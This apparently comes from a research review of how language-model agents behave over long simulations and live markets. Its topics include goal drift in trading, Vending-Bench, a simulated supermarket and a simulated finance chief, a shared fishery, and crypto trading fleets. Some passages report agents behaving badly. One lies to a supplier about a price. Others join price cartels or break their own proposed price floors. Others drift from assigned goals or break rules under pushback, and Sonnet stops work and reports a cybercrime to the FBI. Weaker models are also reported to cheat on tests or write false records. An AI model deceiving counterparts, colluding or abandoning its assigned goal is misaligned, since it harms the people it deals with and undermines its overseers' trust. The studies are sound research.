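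### Whether the stated goals changed too

At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state the goal it was "generally following". Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified each answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture of the two.

The models' stated goals and behaviour mostly drifted together. GPT-4o mini drifted most, and it stated a drifted goal in a large majority of its runs under pressure. Every model that stated drifted goals did so more often when the researchers added pressure. This counts against the idea that models generally keep stating the right goal while pursuing another.

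How often a model stated a drifted goal did not always match how much its trading drifted. After first phases of 32 and 64 quarters without pressure, Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o on both scores but stated a drifted goal more often. The clearest exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs and never drifted in what it bought. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the conference version of the study, reports that its inaction score was 0.72 in the hardest setting, with pressure and a first phase of 64 quarters, which means that on average at least 72 percent of its final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks. In one run with those settings, it described minimising emissions as "a binary mandate".

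It also compares only the share of runs with a drifted statement and the average drift score for each model and setting, so it doesn't show whether the runs with drifted statements were the ones with drifted portfolios. The agent stated its goal after trading, with the whole record in view, and could have inferred the goal from its own purchases. Haiku did something like this in one run, when it recalled both phases of its instructions in detail, then wrote that it was now in "a pure performance maximization mode". This accurately describes an agent that has abandoned its goal, but it doesn't show whether a stated goal guides later decisions.

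Reasons written during a quarter can look different. In a sample quarter that Arike and colleagues print, the agent wrote that it would "preserve alignment" with the low-emission phase it was in. It then ordered stock in two clean-energy companies and two oil companies, allocating 25% of its budget to each. The oil orders failed only because those stocks weren't available. The agent then described its investments as consistent with the phase's "low-emission focus".

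Asking an agent to state its goal can also change what it does next. After GPT-4o stated its goal at the end of one run, it reviewed its portfolio and identified two high-emission stocks to sell immediately. If researchers had asked for the goal every quarter, they might have measured less drift.

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, had five models manage portfolios over a simulated year and found that the agents' allocations systematically failed to follow their own written analysis. They measured this gap as 0.30 in the simulation and 0.23 in a short live test. Their result is compatible with that of Arike and colleagues, who asked which of two goals an agent was following, while Qu and Chen compared its allocations with its analysis. For example, an agent can pursue profit throughout and still buy too little of the stock it rates highest.

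### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments with newer models and a simpler score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

If an agent has 70% of its money in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones, its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.3. For a fully invested agent, the score equals the unsuitable share. Unspent money counts half as much as money in unsuitable stocks, so an agent with 70% in suitable stocks, 10% in unsuitable ones and 20% in cash scores 0.2. The score describes the portfolio at one moment, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

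GPT-4o mini drifted from its profit goal under 30 quarters of pressure to cut emissions, while every newer model showed zero or near-zero drift. The newer models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning.

Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The new model received the full record as if it had made those decisions itself, and traded for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so their ranking might have been different with another run.

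The models did worse when they took over after a change of goal. GPT-4o mini first spent 32 quarters minimising emissions, as instructed. It was then supposed to maximise profit, and traded for ten more quarters before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within the next ten quarters. Most of the others named profit as the goal and put each new budget into high-growth stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

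The score penalizes this failure heavily. Suppose an agent inherits 90 in unsuitable stocks and receives 10 a quarter, which it always invests correctly. If prices stay flat, its drift is 0.90 after the first quarter and still 0.47 after the tenth. From the score alone, a reader might think the agent was pursuing the wrong goal about half the time.

### Why agents keep the old stocks

One explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous, since "Use 100% of your quarterly budget" might refer only to new money. To test this, Menon and colleagues compared that prompt with one that explicitly included previous investments "that can be sold if no longer optimal". In takeovers under pressure, GPT-5 mini drifted with the original wording but consistently recovered with the clearer one. The clearer prompt made little or no difference for the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly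 more with it.

Ambiguity therefore explains much of GPT-5 mini's drift but not the general pattern. Arike and colleagues' prompt explicitly told agents to sell high-emission stocks, but the agents often kept them. Qwen3 showed a knowing-doing gap in one of Menon and colleagues' runs with the clearer prompt. It called two poor performers "prime candidates for sale" but kept them, saying it had "no explicit sell orders", which contradicted the prompt.

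The agent may also drift because it imitates a long record of one kind of trade, much as the smallest model in the bandit experiments copied repeated button presses. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's first-phase messages with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random strings in the record. When they filled the same space with one repeated token, most drift scores stayed low, so length alone was not the main cause. They call the evidence for imitation suggestive because most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

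Imitation fits the models that kept buying the wrong stocks. It fits less well with those that bought the right stocks but kept the old ones, since their purchases no longer followed the record. Their behaviour looks more like inertia, a tendency to leave existing holdings alone unless something forces a decision. But inertia can't fully explain the drift either. When Arike and colleagues erased the record at the end of the first phase and left the portfolio intact, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. If the agents had simply never sold, it would still have risen, so most of them presumably did sell.

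The two explanations may be related. An agent that sees a record of 40 quarters of buying and hardly any selling could learn to buy every quarter, whatever its goal. Researchers could check this by giving a new agent a record in which the earlier agent often sold stocks. If the new agent then sold its unsuitable holdings, imitation would explain the apparent inertia.

In two further tests by Menon and colleagues, the results varied greatly with the model and the task. In one, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

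The other test replaced the fund with a hospital emergency queue, in which the agent had to place insured patients first. Most models recovered from inherited drift there. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is simpler. Recovery may also be easier because patients leave the queue, so old mistakes disappear without the agent reversing them.

The newest models still have some trouble with work inherited from another model. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 81 percent of these cases on average, ranging from 64 percent for Opus 5.5 to 98 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Each model's score covers only tasks it could solve by itself, so its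 failures don't simply reflect a lack of ability.

### Traders with assigned traits

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether assigned traits predict when simulated traders change strategy. An assigned trait is a looser commitment than an assigned goal. Their 32 agents traded five real stocks using prices from 2024. Half started as technical traders, who look at price trends, and half as fundamental traders, who look at company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent decided whether to switch and explained why.

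The prompt gave each agent a strong or weak version of each of four traits. Loss aversion should make an agent keep its strategy after bad results. Herding should draw it to the majority's strategy, and sensitivity to relative wealth should draw it to whichever strategy has earned more. Sensitivity to mispricing should move it towards fundamental trading when prices differ from companies' underlying value.

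For each trait, Li and colleagues scored how well the agents' behaviour fitted the prediction, then compared the 16 agents that had the strong version of the trait with the other 16. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.50 means no difference.

| Trait | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 72B |
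|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Herding | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Relative wealth | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Mispricing | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Only loss aversion had a statistically significant effect in all four models. The two results of 0.68 were also significant, each with a p-value of 0.04, but they are less convincing because the 12 tests of the last three traits would produce 0.6 significant results on average even if those traits had no effect.

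The test can detect the traits. When Li and colleagues ran it on simple programs that followed rules from financial theory, all four effects appeared. None of them appeared among language-model agents without assigned traits.

Even the result for loss aversion has another possible explanation. The score measures how far an agent's returns fell before it decided to keep its strategy, so it also rises if the agent's returns swing more. The instructions for daily trading also included the trait and told agents to hold on to losing stocks, so it could have changed their returns without affecting how they chose a strategy. The mispricing score has a different problem, because it depends partly on returns over the following 20 days, which no agent could have known.

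The prompt for each review also gave the agents the goal of maximising profit, so an agent that ignored the crowd may have been following that goal at the expense of its trait. The written explanations don't settle this. In August, one agent with strong herding and wealth sensitivity switched to technical trading, which 25 of the 32 agents were using. It cited both the strategy's popularity and its better results, but the results alone would have justified the switch for an agent pursuing only profit.

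### What an assigned goal can show

In many of the earlier studies, agents wrote their own goals, such as "protect the stock," and observers had to decide what those goals required. In the trading simulation, the researchers gave agents a defined goal and sorted the stocks in advance, so they can tell when an agent departed from the goal and by how much.

But if an agent assigned a goal writes "my goal is to minimise emissions" and buys accordingly, both the sentence and the purchase could come directly from the prompt. The match shows that the agent follows instructions over a long task, but not that a goal it brings up itself, such as building a reputation or staying solvent, would influence its decisions in the same way. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study goals that models acquire in training.

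Departures from an assigned goal can reveal more about a model's own priorities. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then added code comments supporting the opposite. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to put speed ahead of security checks, it broke the rule in none of its ten runs at first and in all of them by the ninth of twelve tasks. It rarely broke the reverse rule. Yet GPT-5 mini was one of the two steadiest models in the takeovers under pressure, so a model that holds to one goal may not hold to another. On privacy, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and stopped protecting user data when comments presented the data as useful.

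To study goals that models cite on their own, researchers could run the trading simulation without assigning a goal. The agent would state its aim in the first quarter, and the researchers would sort the stocks by how well they fit that aim before the agent traded. In half the runs, they would then delete the statement from the record. If the agent kept to its aim only when it could reread the statement, the written text would be causing it to do so. If it kept to the aim either way, the statement would have described a preference that the model already had.

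## Simulated businesses and shared resources

In the trading simulation, an agent that drifted from its goal could sell the unsuitable stocks a quarter later. In other long simulations, an agent may not be able to correct its mistakes, because the run ends when a business runs out of cash or a lake runs out of fish. A sound policy usually requires the agent to hold back now, or to invest early in something it will need much later. Agents readily describe such policies, and their results differ widely from run to run. Most researchers report only the results, so the evidence about agents' reasons comes mainly from a few logs.

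### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language-model agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, waits a few days for delivery, and has a second agent stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each task is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages while seeing only the last 30,000 tokens of the record and whatever notes the agent looks up.

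Each model played five times, and one person played once.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet averaged more than twice the human's result but sold nothing in one of its runs. Judging from the logs, such failures probably come from the agents' own mistakes. Demand in the simulation varies with the weather, the season and random noise, but this variation can hardly explain a run without a single sale.

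Most breakdowns began on the morning an order was due. The agent had the delivery date from a supplier's email and assumed the goods were already in storage, although they might arrive later that day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, and the second agent reported an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but many agents looked for a more serious cause.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model also got a rule wrong and believed it would fail after ten days without sales. It announced that it was closing the business, noticed that its account was still losing $2 a day, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it refused because "The business is dead", although it still had $476 of its original $500. The refusal was consistent with the model's stated belief, so a coder who compared its reasons with its actions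 would find no mismatch, even though the belief was wrong.

o3-mini's worst run does contain a mismatch between words and actions. The model wrote again and again that it would now advance to the next day, but it typed this as ordinary text instead of submitting the command, and so did nothing for about 1,300 messages. In Wang's poker experiment, the step from announced to submitted move almost never failed.

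Limited memory doesn't seem to explain why the models stopped making sales. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the two dates had a correlation of only 0.17. GPT-4o mini even did worse with a longer memory. Keeping notes didn't necessarily help either. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day but never retrieved any of them, so a summary could no longer affect its decisions once it had dropped out of the visible record.

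Backlund and Petersson read the logs to explain failures, but they didn't label the reasons or test whether they predicted decisions.

### Vending machines in 2026

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores models only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094.

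If the ± figures are standard deviations, Astra's results varied by about 7 percent of its average and Opus 5's by 19 percent. Even if they are standard errors, none of the ten runs can have ended near zero, because one such run would have made the ± figure larger. The total collapses of 2025 have evidently become rare among the best models.

Even so, their long-term policy isn't necessarily a good one. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, about four times Astra's average. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model suspected throughout the simulated year that it was taking a test, and recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates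 demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices.

Some suppliers in this simulation cheat or disappear, so small orders make sense for an agent that expects this. The model's suspicion that it is being tested may explain its small orders, or the two may be unrelated. A researcher could check by removing the signs of a test, or by telling the model that it is in one, and comparing order sizes.

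Some of the best evidence on models' reasons comes from the emails they send as agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares models' private reasoning with what they told suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule separates lies from memory errors, which comparing emails with prices could not do.

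As in Payne's nuclear crises, a false public statement of this kind may fit the agent's private reasoning. The same post also gives an example of consistency over many turns, in which Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times, rejected the idea every time and never took part. Its predecessor, Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in the Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location.

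A model in the Arena can soon act against a plan it has declared. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The suggestion may have been deceptive from the start, or the model may have changed its plan when its rivals responded.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models rationalise their misconduct to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. If so, their written reasons don't faithfully reflect why they acted. But quotations alone can't establish this; it would also take experiments like those that edit a model's reasoning.

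Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real businesses and real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher. Advertising and product development rarely pay off within 77 hours, so ranking by profit over that period favours agents that don't invest, regardless of what they write about growth.

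### A supermarket and its cheapest suppliers

*RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket in which the agent sets prices, orders stock, picks suppliers and decides what goes on the shelves. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran it for up to 180 days. Few survived to the end, and the best were far behind a reference program that had information the agents lacked.

The choice of supplier comes close to a test of short-sightedness. Each product has five possible suppliers, which differ in price, quality and speed. Poor quality leads to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later sales. The models chose the cheapest supplier 55.6 percent of the time and the best-quality one 21.5 percent of the time. Random selection would pick the best-quality supplier 20 percent of the time, so quality seems to have hardly influenced the models' choices.

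Ignorance could explain this behavior, even though it looks like greed. The agents often checked prices but less often looked for signs of quality. An agent that never finds out which supplier is reliable can't deliberately choose that supplier, even if customer loyalty is really its goal. The best-quality supplier may also be too expensive to be worth using.

The agents were also inconsistent over time. The reference program looked up or acted on 38 products a day, while the models did so for between 1 and 8. They ignored most of what the shop sold, and a plan for the whole shop can't work that way. After acting on a product, the reference program acted on it again within a week 99 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 44 percent for GPT-5.5. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, since an agent with a stable plan might well leave a product alone for a week.

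The first version of *RetailBench*, from March 2026, proposed a remedy called Evolving Strategy & Execution, which separates strategic reasoning from the actions that carry the strategy out. This could also help researchers, who can compare the written strategy with each day's orders. It can't ensure that the orders follow the strategy. In the household tasks run by Oota and colleagues, agents regularly departed from plans that were in front of them.

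The June version still lists the lack of a consistent long-term policy among the three main causes of failure. This diagnosis is based on what the agents did, not what they wrote. It also uses each model's strongest run, so it gives little information about how results vary between runs, and it doesn't separate the effects of each failing. *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, also found a substantial gap between models and people across 48 runs with eight models.

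### Eleven years as a finance chief

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built the simulation in which foresight matters most. In EnterpriseArena, the agent is the chief financial officer of a consumer-lending company that starts with $15 million. It has to keep cash above zero for 132 months. Each month it can look up information, but it can take only one of three actions:

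- close the books, which produces accurate accounts
- ask investors or lenders for money
- pass

A company should raise money before it needs it, because a request can fail and the money from a successful one takes one to six months to arrive. The economy turns bad around months 40 to 60, when most companies in the simulation fail. At the end, a surviving company's score is five times its yearly revenue plus its cash, minus $5,000 for each use of an information tool.

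| Player | Runs survived | Months spent closing the books | Months passed | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | 94.3% | 2.3% | $207.1m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 28.1% | 58.4% | $92.4m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 10.0% | 82.9% | $61.9m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 26.4% | 69.5% | $31.3m |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 0.0% | 94.8% | $25.9m |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.6% | 99.1% | $1.7m |

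Overall, 16 percent of the models' runs survived, and five of the eleven models did not survive any run. The survival rates in the paper's table average 19 percent, and Gemini's 50 percent rate is impossible with five runs, so some models probably had fewer than five. All eleven models predate the GPT-6 models that lead Vending-Bench 2, and current agents may do better.

Han and colleagues emphasise that a model with 9 billion parameters beat a related model with 397 billion, surviving in four of five runs compared with one of five. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

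The human result also calls for caution. The two professionals had the same lengths of experience, more than 8 and more than 14 years, as the two experts who checked the simulator's full course of events, so they may have been the same people. If so, they may have known that a downturn was coming, which would make their early fundraising less remarkable.

The simulator randomly varies the company's margins, growth and collections each month, as well as the outcome, size and delay of each funding round. Llama-3.3-70B never asked for money, and its other two actions, closing the books and passing, don't change the cash balance, so its decisions could not have affected when the company failed. The company survived 38 months on average, but this still varied across runs with a standard deviation of 11 months, all of it due to the simulator's monthly noise.

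For models that did raise money, the spread in results reflects both luck and judgement. Running each model several times with the same random numbers in the simulator would show how much variation the model itself adds.

### How GPT-5.4 lost track of its cash

Han and colleagues also analyse the reasoning in two failed runs. In one, GPT-5.4 initially diagnoses the problem very well. It reads the accounts, finds that new loans consume far more cash than the business generates, and writes that "survival depends on moderating growth or raising capital soon".

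GPT-5.4 then runs a twelve-month forecast. The forecasting tool assumes by default that the company lends at 6 percent. GPT-5.4 notices that actual market rates are much lower but leaves the assumption unchanged. The forecast shows cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million, and the model concludes that it doesn't need to raise capital that month.

Events supported the forecast at first, and cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24. GPT-5.4's mistake was to judge an eleven-year period by one favourable year and then not reassess. It passed every month from 1 to 27 and used no tools in 15 of the first 26. Cash fell to $1.9 million in month 34 but recovered to about $15 million by month 52, and the model went back to passing without checking first.

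| Month | Actual cash | Cash the model cited |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | $34.4m | $37.4m |
| 54 | $13.9m | $14.8m |
| 57 | $6.3m | $10.66m |
| 58 | $0.55m | $6.3m |

In month 57, the model wrote that cash was healthy and that the key was to "avoid unnecessary dilution or debt and preserve cash", but the company failed in month 59.

Each month's stated reason matches that month's action. A company with healthy cash and no debt has little need for a loan, so turning one down makes sense. Preserving cash was also a sound strategy, but it failed because the agent relied on an out-of-date number. The harness contributed to this because it clears the conversation every month and carries over only the agent's saved notes, which are probably where the old figures came from. But the agent could have checked its balance at any time. Checking in all 132 months would have reduced the final score by $660,000,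 a small amount compared with the professionals' average score of $152 million.

The delay made the error more serious. Money from a successful request had a two-in-three chance of arriving by month 58 if the request was made in month 54, but only a one-in-six chance if it was made in month 57.

One part of the stated reason was wrong even with correct figures. In month 58 GPT-5.4 correctly described the score as revenue plus cash, but in the same sentence it gave dilution as a reason not to raise money. Dilution means that existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company after it sells new shares. The score doesn't deduct anything for dilution, and money from new shares counts in full as cash. GPT-5.4 had applied a concern from ordinary corporate finance that didn't serve its goal.

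Qwen3.5-9B, the model that usually survived, reached a similar "low risk" conclusion in the first month. It closed the books immediately and asked for money by month 3, saying it had to expand its lending aggressively. It built up a reserve, while the agent that wrote about preserving cash ran out. Someone who classified the agents' stated reasons as cautious or reckless would have predicted the opposite outcomes.

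In the other failed run, Qwen3.5-397B made dozens of forecasts and, in month 18, adopted a strategy of growing its lending by 3 percent. None of its three actions sets the growth rate, so the 3 percent was only an input to the forecasting tool. The loan portfolio kept shrinking, even though each new forecast supported the plan. The model did not ask for money until month 33, when it had $261,000 left, and the company failed before any could arrive.

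Both logs come from failed runs that Han and colleagues picked as illustrations. Surviving runs may contain just as many outdated numbers and imaginary strategies, but nobody has counted them.

### Five agents and one lake

In a business simulation, an agent's results depend on its own decisions and on chance. With a shared resource, they also depend on other agents' decisions. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' fishery from the opening example, five agents privately choose their catches each month, learn what the others took, and then discuss the lake as a group.

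Piatti and colleagues measure survival as the number of months before the lake collapses, up to 12. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with the most the lake can sustain, which is 50 tons a month or 600 in a year:

efficiency = total catch / 600, up to a maximum of 1

The two measures can diverge, as these invented groups show.

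| Group's catch | Months survived | Total catch | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tons every month | 12 | 600 | 100% |
| 25 tons every month | 12 | 300 | 50% |
| 60 tons a month while it lasts | Collapses in month 3 | 160 | 27% |
| Everything at once | Collapses in month 1 | 100 | 17% |

The second group survives by catching less than it safely could, which leaves the lake in perfect health. Its catches fit a stated goal of protecting the lake, but not the goal of getting the largest catch over the year.

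Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. The researchers separately tested whether models could work out the effects of a catch, and attributed most failures to an inability to reason about how their actions would affect the group in the long run. By this account, most failures came from poor reasoning, not from failing to act on sound reasoning.

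In support of this, agents did much better when the prompt included a statement that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the statement also gives agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped more with arithmetic than with moral reasoning. Asking agents the universalisation question without giving them the amount would separate the two effects.

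Other agents' choices can make a consistent agent look erratic. In this invented run, four agents each take a tenth of the stock, following the rule "take my fair share of what the lake can spare". The fifth takes 15 tons every month.

| Month | Stock | Each careful agent takes | The fifth takes | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 15 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 9.0 | 15 | 39.0 |
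| 3 | 78 | 7.8 | 15 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 63.6 | 6.4 | 15 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 46.3 | 4.6 | 15 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 15 | 0.4 |

The lake's fish stock collapsed in the sixth month. The careful agents' catches fell by three-quarters, although their rule never changed, while the agent that caused the collapse had the steadiest catches of the five.

If the careful agents had instead written "keep the lake from shrinking", their catch of 9 tons each in month 2 would have broken the rule. With a neighbour taking 15 tons, the rule would have allowed them only 7.5.

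To find out what a single model contributes, a researcher could replace its four neighbours with simple programs that follow fixed rules and repeat the run many times. If the neighbours' rules and the starting stock are the same each time, any difference between runs must originate in the model's choices.

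## Agents trading in live markets

Researchers can't rerun a real market from the same starting point, but they can observe thousands of agents making decisions for weeks at real prices, under settings chosen by users who want to make money. The largest record comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DX Research Group, which runs both platforms they studied, so they have an interest in their main conclusion that the software around a model matters more than the model. However, they also report that their agents lost money and that they retracted three of their own earlier findings.

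### Two fleets of traders

On the first platform, DX Terminal Pro, users put real Ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. For 21 days in February and March 2026, Qwen3-235B managed every vault. About every five minutes, it had to decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing, and it could trade 12 newly launched joke currencies known as memecoins. Users could write a strategy and adjust five sliders for settings such as trading activity and trade size, but they couldn't choose trades.

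The median vault returned 49 percent of what its user put in. Fees may explain more of that loss than bad choices of coin. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so buying a coin and selling it again cost about 4.5 percent. Doing this fifteen times with a whole vault would halve it even if prices never moved.

On the second platform, DXAP, users created between 500 and 599 agents from June to August 2026, with roughly 100 active at a time. Most were paper traders, which traded $10,000 in pretend money at live prices. They dealt in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. They made money on 41 percent of completed trades in a four-day sample, compared with 50 percent for ordinary traders on the same exchange.

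### Leverage and liquidation

Perpetual futures let traders take positions larger than the money they put up, called margin. With leverage of 5, a trader with $1,000 of margin controls a $5,000 position, so a 1 percent change in price adds or removes 5 percent of the margin. If the price moves too far against the trader, the exchange closes the position before the loss exceeds the margin. This forced closure, called liquidation, costs the trader most or all of the margin.

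For a trader betting that the price will rise,

liquidation price = entry price × (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

Here L is the leverage and m is the maintenance margin, the minimum share of the position's value that the trader's own money must cover. The paper-trading software set m at 0.4 percent, so a position is liquidated after the price falls 49.8 percent at a leverage of 2, 19.7 percent at 5 and 9.6 percent at 10. The real exchange would liquidate positions roughly twice as early, so the DXAP figures probably understate the danger.

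A fall of 19.7 percent is unlikely in a calm market but quite possible in a volatile one. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six bands by how much each coin's price had varied from hour to hour over the previous day.

| Volatility band | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
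| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5.0 in every volatility band. The correlation between volatility and leverage was also practically zero, so there is little sign that leverage changed with volatility among the other positions. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24, or about 4.9, times as large as an hourly one. With leverage of 5, liquidation was therefore about 13 typical daily moves away in the calmest band and 2.3 in the most volatile. But the liquidation rate stops rising after the third band, so volatility alone can't explain which positions were liquidated.

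An agent that keeps its leverage constant may be following its user's instructions. Each step up on the user's risk slider was associated with an extra 0.425 of leverage, and when users named a figure in their written strategy, agents followed it closely. If a user asks for leverage of 5 and the agent uses 5 in every market, its decisions contradict its stated reasons only if it also wrote that it had adjusted its position for volatility.

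### Agents that stated the danger and traded the same way

The platform's developers tried to make agents consider liquidation by requiring them to calculate and state their distance from it before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45.0 percent of entries, but they sized those positions the same as the rest. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for those without one.

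These rates don't show that stating the risk caused harm, because the statements were not randomly assigned to entries. Agents that gave the distance may have had riskier strategies or different users. Barton and colleagues interpret the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. If position sizes were the same, something else must have caused the extra liquidations, such as the choice of coin or how long the agent held the position.

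One group of agents could account for nearly the whole gap. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that chased rising or falling prices and whose users had set trading frequency to the maximum. These agents held about 11 percent of the positions, so roughly 18 percent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 percent of other agents' positions. If all of them stated their distance, and stating it had no effect, the liquidation rate would be about 5.5 percent with a statement and 1.4 percent without. Barton and colleagues don't report how often this group made the statement, so this is only a possibility.

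The unchanged position sizes are more relevant to whether agents use what they write. The model wrote down a number that mattered for its survival, but the number made no visible difference to its decision. However, stating a distance doesn't commit an agent to any particular action. In Wang's poker experiment, the rule specified which move the model had to make given its estimate, whereas the instruction to the trading agents apparently didn't specify what distance was too short. If a user's settings had already fixed the leverage, the calculation could have had little effect on the decision.

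A better test would start from saved trading situations and add the instruction to a random half of them. Some instructions could include a rule, such as halving the position if liquidation is less than three typical daily moves away. An agent that then stated a distance of two daily moves but kept its full position would clearly be acting against its own reasoning.

### Causes that the reasons leave out

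Each DXAP agent saw a list of nine coins, made up of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents chose listed coins for 46.5 percent of their entries, compared with 8.9 percent expected by chance. Coins that move sharply are attractive even without a list, so to test whether the list itself influenced agents, Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which wasn't. The two usually differ very little, but agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. The estimated effect of being on the list was a ratio of 1.75 (interval 1.49 to 2.06).

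An agent that picks the third coin in the list may write that the coin has strong momentum. This is true, but the fourth coin has nearly the same momentum, so the reason doesn't explain why the agent chose the third. Reading a single rationale wouldn't reveal the list's influence on the choice.

Barton and colleagues also conclude that sliders and other settings shape behaviour more than strategy text does, but their evidence is mixed. On Terminal Pro, agents with the lowest activity setting traded on 3.95 percent of turns when the text urged them to trade, compared with 1.51 percent otherwise, so the text had an effect but the slider limited it. On DXAP, strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider, so an agent that traded all day on a low setting could appear to ignore its instructions while following the written ones.

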